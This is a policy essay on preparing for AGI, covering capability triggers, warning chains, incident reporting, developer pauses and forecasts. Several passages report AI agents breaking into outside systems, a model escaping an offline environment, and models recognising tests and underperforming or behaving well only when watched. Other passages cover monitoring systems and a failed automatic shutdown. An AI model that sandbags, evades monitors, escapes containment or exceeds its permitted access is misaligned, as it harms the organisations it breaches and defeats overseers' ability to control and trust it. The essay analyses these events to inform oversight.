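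Supporters of AGI as a trigger could object that a list of specific dangers leaves out generality itself. Models might stay just below every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research, yet become good enough at ordinary work to replace a large part of the workforce. This is a fair point, and unemployment figures would show the change late. A labour ministry might therefore use the Remote Labor Index, deciding now to start upgrading its benefit system when models from two developers pass 50%. Developers could train their models to do well on the index, and freelance projects don't represent the whole economy. But the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% while US unemployment stayed low, so the index would at least have given the ministry some notice.

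More triggers also mean more decisions that people can dispute. If a company denies that its model has crossed a capability threshold, a second trigger based on computation doesn't settle that dispute. The plan should name a judge for each trigger and set a deadline for the ruling, say 30 days. If the judge misses the deadline, the least burdensome measures should start anyway.

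## Would a warning be seen in time and acted on?

A plan with good triggers and a judge for each can still fail if the judge learns too late what has happened. For a warning to be useful, somebody has to detect the sign of danger and report it to people who can respond, and those people have to believe it and act on it.

Suppose each of these four links works 80% of the time. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that a warning gets through all four is

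0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A chain of four fairly reliable links therefore fails more often than it works. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, each link would have to work about 95% of the time.

In practice the links affect one another, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It would be 80% if all four links failed on the same faint, ambiguous warnings and let every other warning through, and 20% if every failure hit a different warning. Obvious events raise the figure, because a break-in that the FBI already knows about is hard to doubt or ignore. But strengthening one link can weaken another. If a more sensitive monitor raised detection from 80% to 95%, but caused so many false alarms that belief fell from 80% to 60%, the chain would work only 36% of the time.

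The calculation also leaves out second warnings and delays. If the victim of an attack has a separate, equally reliable chain, the chance that at least one warning gets through rises to about 65%. But a warning can pass every link and still arrive months late, as one did in Australia in 2026.

### Detecting the sign

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and a test is informative only if the model behaves in it much as it would elsewhere. Some models can tell that they are being tested. If such a model performs below its real ability, its score can stay under a threshold that its ability has crossed. The model may underperform deliberately, or because training taught it to be cautious whenever a task looks artificial, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

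Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. If a model breaks its rules in 20% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its testers will see a failure rate of 2%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 20%.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or monitor the model during ordinary work. Monitoring is harder to fool because there is no test for the model to recognise, but developers learn of a problem only when the model is already doing real work.

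In July 2026 an insecure cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI let agents running with reduced safeguards break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and compromise parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring failed, and others detected and contained the attack without it.

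OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives part of the explanation. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its best models and their largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity it covers.

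OpenAI's new safety monitoring system first uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that read what the model did and how it reasoned. The detectors matter because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

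Some evidence suggests that the monitoring improved. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An earlier incident had gone unnoticed for a week. But one fast alert is weak evidence of how many escapes the monitors miss, because nobody has a record of the missed ones.

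### Reporting it

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and file names, but that OpenAI had no indication the agent had reached patients' personal details. The harm was small, but the warning took three months to reach the top of the Australian government.

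Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| What had to happen | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
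| The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials hear of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the incident, which it found by reviewing billions of test and training runs. A law requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only about four weeks, so a reporting deadline needs to be paired with a requirement to look for incidents.

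The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it in a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI could have telephoned, but the government had chosen that inbox as the channel. The contact lists that emergency planners recommend would have fixed this problem at almost no cost.

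Australia has since decided to make reporting compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that on 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Officials would still have to specify how many hours "rapidly" allows and when that period begins. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

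Badly designed penalties could backfire. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking, and told the Australians, who would probably never have found out otherwise. A company that expects the same punishment for an incident it reports as for one it hides has less reason to search its records, so concealment should carry the heavier penalty.

Outsiders can sometimes report what a company has missed or would rather not discuss. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that in September the evaluator Transluce said agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. In November OpenAI brought Transluce, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR into the company for a pilot. The pilot, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,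 has rules for settling disputes and publishing results. It gives warnings another route out of the company, although OpenAI still chooses which organisations take part.

### Believing it

People who receive warnings often have good reason to doubt them. Suppose a developer does a million runs and ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff will then receive about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so each alert has less than a 1% chance of being real. Even an accurate monitor can therefore fail to protect anyone, because engineers have reason to ignore its alerts.

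OpenAI's August rules deal with this by putting the burden of proof on anyone who would dismiss an alarm. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams each get an urgent message. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would be a terrible rule for a power grid, but it is a good one for a training run, which can start again an hour later.

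Governments usually have to gather the proof themselves. Services Australia's security staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness OpenAI had described. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office had received documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents, but judged the documents insufficient.

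Experts who accept the same facts can also disagree about how alarming those facts are. Anthropic had its own incident in the summer, when a recent model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. The Next Web reported that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page report on its risks and said that pausing work on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. By late November Anthropic had delayed training its next model, so it had apparently changed its opinion of the danger or of the drawbacks of caution.

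### Acting on it: Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would fall behind. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly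 rather than bind itself in advance, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it considers itself to be leading the race and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that the change showed a company moving into "triage mode", because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes the remark. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, calling this kind of revision a "moving goalpost" and recommending that Anthropic reverse it.

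Anthropic's argument about competitors has limits but is sound, particularly if the company that stops is the most careful of the leading developers. Asking the leader to wait also makes some sense, since it can pause for a few weeks and still be ahead.

But the old pledge was needed only when stopping would go against Anthropic's interests, since nobody needs a promise to do what already benefits them. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it kept the pledge only until the thresholds came close enough for it to matter. The new conditions are also much easier to escape. Anthropic judges both whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant. If every developer had the same clause, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and if two were roughly level, each could sincerely believe that the other was ahead.

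### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's conduct that summer, however, suggests that a developer may act on a warning. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required this. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

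OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI acted alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, explaining why it did not need to pause. OpenAI's decision doesn't fit a strong version of the argument from competition, which holds that no company can stop unless its rivals do.

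The second pause followed the escape of 20 September. TechSpot reported that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it appeared, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had seen the warning. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It will not resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run instead.

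OpenAI seems to have learned from the failed shutdown. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new arrangements. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains. Output from frontier research models also stops if the system breaks down. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the standards.

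OpenAI wants these reviews to develop into safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. OpenAI's reviewers work for the company, whereas in aviation somebody outside the company can reject the safety case.

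The pauses are limited as evidence in other ways. They were short, and Astra was on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that it might be Critical. They came soon after embarrassing incidents, although OpenAI denied that the August measures were a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. After the September escape, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Without a condition fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a pause ended because the problem was solved or because the company no longer wanted to wait.

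### What governments did after the break-in

Politicians reacted quickly to the attack on Hugging Face, which led to the AI Kill Switch Act, the White House Accord and, by September, a Senate investigation. The legal response has been slower, and neither the Act nor the Accord has yet created a legal duty.

Officials with existing powers got further. The EU's AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the office was still assessing the replies in early December, ahead of possible formal investigations. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes.

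About four and a half months after the disclosure, no government is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to change how it trains or tests a model. By then the company had paused twice and rebuilt much of its monitoring. This is a point in favour of developers acting first, since no court could have done it in August. But a less willing developer could have carried on throughout.

### How outside experts rate the developers

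Before these pauses, outside reviewers had a low opinion of the industry's preparations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents, test results and survey answers, and a panel of seven experts graded each company in each area. The final scores are averages of the panel's grades.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ just short of a B−. OpenAI, with 2.28, and Google DeepMind, with 2.01, both got a C, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The grades varied a good deal by area.

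| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 of 9 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at having a credible plan for AI that could escape human control. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

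The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not a neutral party, and its panel's individual grades are confidential. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face and both pauses. But one of its recommendations looks very sound in hindsight. It urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread. OpenAI had adopted a review at that stage by November, after a summer of incidents inside its own research environments.

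### What would decide between the two readings

In 2026, Anthropic withdrew a safety commitment that might one day have delayed it by months or lost it its position in the race, while OpenAI kept one that took a few weeks and some computing power. Critics can cite the first decision as proof that safety commitments give way under competition, and supporters can cite the second as proof that they work. A company willing to make small sacrifices for safety but not large ones would have made both decisions.

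The pauses should therefore persuade a doubter only a little. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that commitments generally work and that they give way whenever keeping them would hurt the developer. She would expect a two-week pause after an alarming test with 90% probability on the first view, and might still expect it with 60% probability on the second, because such a short pause does the developer little harm. Seeing one should raise her confidence that commitments work from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a developer stopped for three months while a rival released a better model, which she would expect with 50% probability on the first view and 5% on the second. That should raise her confidence from 50% to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but with any sensible ones the three-month pause would be much stronger evidence.

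It would also help to see a company pause when no scandal was in the news, and to see one publish its conditions for restarting and let an outsider confirm that it had met them. The embedded assessors could confirm this if their agreements allowed it. Governments could make pausing easier by applying a rule to every developer, or at least by clarifying that companies may lawfully agree to slow down together. Such agreements are risky at present. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

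OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligence is not yet a test of this kind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an outside summary, the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what a company would have to show before passing it. Until someone settles both, a company can endorse the idea without accepting any specific restriction.

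The hardest test of whether a developer would act on a warning may be close. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, EconoTimes reported. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt to development. A model that reached Critical would also be OpenAI's best tool yet for getting ahead of its rivals, so halting would mean giving up far more than either pause in 2026 did. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, and outsiders can at least check whether the new version keeps the halt requirement.

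## Is it too early to prepare?

A government could have well-chosen triggers, and officials who answer the phone at night, and still be wasting its money if AGI is decades away. The case for waiting runs like this:

1. AGI may be far off.
2. Nobody knows what form it will take, so rules written now will fit the wrong technology.
3. Early rules are costly and hard to undo.
4. Governments should therefore wait until they know more.

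Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows how an early rule can go wrong. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, limiting them to four miles an hour on country roads and requiring someone to walk ahead with a red flag. When light motor cars arrived in the 1890s, they also had to travel behind a pedestrian until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

But some early rules stay useful. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made it law in 1990. No laboratory came near the limit until 2016, so it barely restricted research for a quarter of a century. A capability threshold is more like the embryo law, which prohibited an outcome however scientists might reach it, than the locomotive law, which regulated how people operated a particular machine.

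The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that governments will still be able to act once they know more. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but don't yet know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town planner in 1910 could have cheaply laid out a city for trams and bicycles, but had no idea that cars would congest it. By 1970 the traffic problem was obvious, but redesigning the city would have meant demolishing large parts of the suburbs.

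Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For AGI, that means asking how serious a mistake in each measure would be and how soon anyone would notice it. This is more useful than asking whether preparation in general is premature.

### Where the forecasts stand

On 13 November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will at least equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

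Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in the subject. Models are still much better at solving problems than at coming up with interesting new ones. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because developers mostly want to know which way of training a model works better, which they can measure.

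In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated whether AI could keep improving itself through many rounds with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he doesn't conclude that governments can wait. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a sensible plan on either estimate.

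Larger groups mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the crowd's median forecast slipped by seven months during a period of rapid progress, from April 2030 in early 2025 to November 2030 in July 2026.

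| Who | What they expect | When, or how likely |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
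| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The experts' estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Because they put the chance of that at 80%, their estimates imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The definition is also demanding. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Falling short in a single occupation, such as tax law, would disqualify it.

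The same experts also gave, on average, a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. Someone can therefore think AGI is probably far off and still expect AI to bring enormous changes within 15 years. All these answers predate the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind.

A government that waits for experts to agree may wait indefinitely, and even if they agreed, much of the uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in an earlier set of forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

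### How earlier forecasts fared

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious, experts somewhat less so, and company leaders a little too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

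AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. Four of five well-known predictions that had come due by September 2026 had failed.

| Prediction | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
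| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |

The two records are compatible because people have tended to underestimate what models can do, while some prominent people have overestimated how quickly workplaces would change. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to come from people with something to sell, and five is a tiny sample. Several of the failed predictions were more premature than foolish. Dario Amodei, for example, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

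AGI may still be far off, but that has become a weaker reason to put off preparing, because recent forecasts mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Future forecasts may not err in the same direction, since forecasters embarrassed by predicting slow progress can easily overcorrect.

### What a programme has to be worth

Suppose a readiness programme costs $100 million a year and would avoid a loss of $10 billion in an AI emergency. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of needing it is more than 1%, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. Now suppose the technology turns out so differently that only a fifth of the plan still fits when the emergency comes. The programme then avoids a loss of only $2 billion, and the chance has to exceed 5%. In general, the programme pays if

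yearly chance of need > yearly cost / (share of the plan that still fits × loss avoided)

If the arrival of very advanced AI is used as a proxy for needing the plan, the forecasts give a rough idea of what the real chance might be. The experts' 20% by 2039 is about 1.7% a year, Erdil's 10% to 20% over three years is between 3.5% and 7%, and Kokotajlo's 50% is about 21%. All three forecasts justify the programme if the plan fits well. If it fits badly, Kokotajlo's still does, Erdil's is borderline and the experts' is too low.

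A government can't predict or control when AGI will arrive, but it could try to make more of its plan useful when that happens, which is partly within its control. If two-fifths of the plan would survive instead of one-fifth, the chance of needing it would only have to exceed 2.5% to justify preparing now.

The example leaves out other benefits and costs. If the programme also saves $60 million a year by limiting ordinary cyberattacks, its net cost is $40 million and the required chance falls to 0.4% if the plan fits. On the other hand, a badly designed rule might keep useful products worth $400 million a year off the market. That loss would not appear in any budget, but it would raise the required chance to 5% if the plan fits, and to 25% if only a fifth of it does.

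The formula also leaves out the time needed to prepare. If hiring and training staff takes four years, a government that starts when the danger reaches 1% a year will have nothing ready for the next four years. Some losses also can't be reversed with money. A country can borrow to repair a power grid, but no sum would restore control over an AI system that people could no longer stop, so it may be reasonable to pay more than the formula allows.

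### Which measures survive the objection

The case for waiting is much better against some measures than others.

| Measure | If AGI is decades away | If the technology changes | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Still helps with decisions about today's AI | Somebody has to rewrite it, cheaply | Nothing to undo |
| Testing capacity | Officials can check products already on sale | Tests expire, but staff and equipment carry over | Easy, since testers can do other work |
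| Exercises | Useful practice for cyberattacks and power cuts | Contacts and habits carry over | Nothing to undo |
| Standing powers | Mostly idle, if officials don't abuse them | Fit if the law names harms, not designs | Needs a new law or an expiry date |
| Binding limits | Cost something every year | May hit the wrong systems | Hard, once companies and inspectors have adapted |

The objection that it is too early to prepare has little force against assessment, testing and exercises. Once models have nearly mastered a test such as FrontierMath, it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, but the people who wrote it can write another.

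Laws that give officials new powers need more care. A law that lets officials demand information about "any model able to disable a power grid" will still make sense if developers replace today's methods of building AI, but a law that refers to a particular kind of model may not. Giving the law an expiry date addresses most of the worry that it would be hard to repeal.

Advocates of waiting are often right about binding limits. A cap on the size of training runs burdens developers immediately, and better algorithms can make it pointless. The exception is a limit set well beyond what anyone can yet do, like the 14-day rule on embryo research, because such a limit doesn't affect today's products.

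### Warning signs and "no-regrets" measures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol of about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants disagreed about when AGI might come and what the term meant. The report therefore suggests that officials watch for specific abilities: automating significant portions of research and development, working alone for long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Participants also wanted officials to watch for an increase in bioweapons activity as models improve.

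The first two signs were partly visible within a year. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In May, METR found that another Anthropic model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about three hours. Experts in the spring survey had expected roughly that level by the end of the year, and the model reached it while the survey was still open. But the federation set no numerical thresholds for its signs, so an official can't tell whether 26% is a "significant portion".

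Participants broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. That holds for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but not knowing what form it will take is a reason to avoid plans that are hard to change. Participants therefore favoured no-regrets measures. The federation's list of options includes government testing, war games, regular exchanges of information with developers, closer work with allies, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

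A simple way to check whether a measure is premature is to ask if a government would pay for it knowing that AGI was 40 years away. It would still pay for exercises and some testing. It probably wouldn't pay for a coordination centre on the scale of the counterterrorism centre, but it might pay for a dozen people with good access.

Even the measures that pass can cause regret. Testers can give false reassurance if a buyer treats a model that passed last year's tests as safe. Sparing companies that report incidents, as participants wanted, could let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting promptly. War games about a race with China could lead officials to expect one, a way of thinking that several participants had warned against.

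Oliver Stephenson, who wrote background papers for the meeting, noted that many of the available policies conflict, and that some would be essential if AGI were imminent but counterproductive if AI developed gradually. He also worried about whether a government that hires slowly could carry any of them out. People who understand the models are scarce, and an expert who spends a week preparing a war game has less time to test models.

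"Low-regrets" would be a better name. The measures are still a good bet, particularly since the early ones are all cheap by government standards. But somebody should check every year or two whether they are worth keeping, and people are less likely to check a measure that supposedly can't go wrong.

### The objection that it is already late

Some forecasters think governments have already waited too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predict that AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also think companies are not on track to align such systems, which makes the pause they want more urgent.

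Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. The tools that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for also take time to build, so a government that waits until it needs them will not have them in time.

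If these people are right, the ranking of measures changes. A six-month assessment, a minor delay when AGI is decades away, would use up half the available time if the danger is a year off. A law that takes three years, as the EU's AI Act did, would arrive in 2029. Binding limits look better, because the technology has less time to change and make them outdated, and there is less chance to correct a disaster.

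The evidence for 2027 is substantial but narrow. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This greatly surprised the AI Futures Project, even though *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. The project is right to revise its model after a failure like that, but outsiders have reason to be wary of the revised version too.

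In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR's finding concerns AI research and gives no evidence that AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. Extra chips for experiments might also explain much of the acceleration. He is particularly doubtful about informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them many times faster. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

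These are good objections, and they make 2027 less likely, but not negligibly unlikely. Suppose a minister thinks Lifland and colleagues have a one-in-five chance of being right, and that if they are wrong, there is no chance of such AI before 2028. They put the odds of such AI by then at roughly even, so she should still put the probability at about 10%, twice what the badly fitting programme needed.

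A 10% chance does not settle whether to pause, because a pause would cost far more than $100 million. Erdil thinks it is too early for one. One argument against pausing now is that people would still not understand what is at stake. A pause that achieved nothing might also make a later one harder to get. Christiano could reply that a year later there may be nobody left who could order one.

The minister can take the cheaper measures without deciding who is right. She can compile a list of emergency contacts by next week and run an exercise within a couple of months. She can also ask parliament for a narrow power to halt a dangerous training run, expiring at the end of 2029. If the forecasts of early AGI are wrong, the power will lapse, and the contacts can still be used in the next cyberattack.
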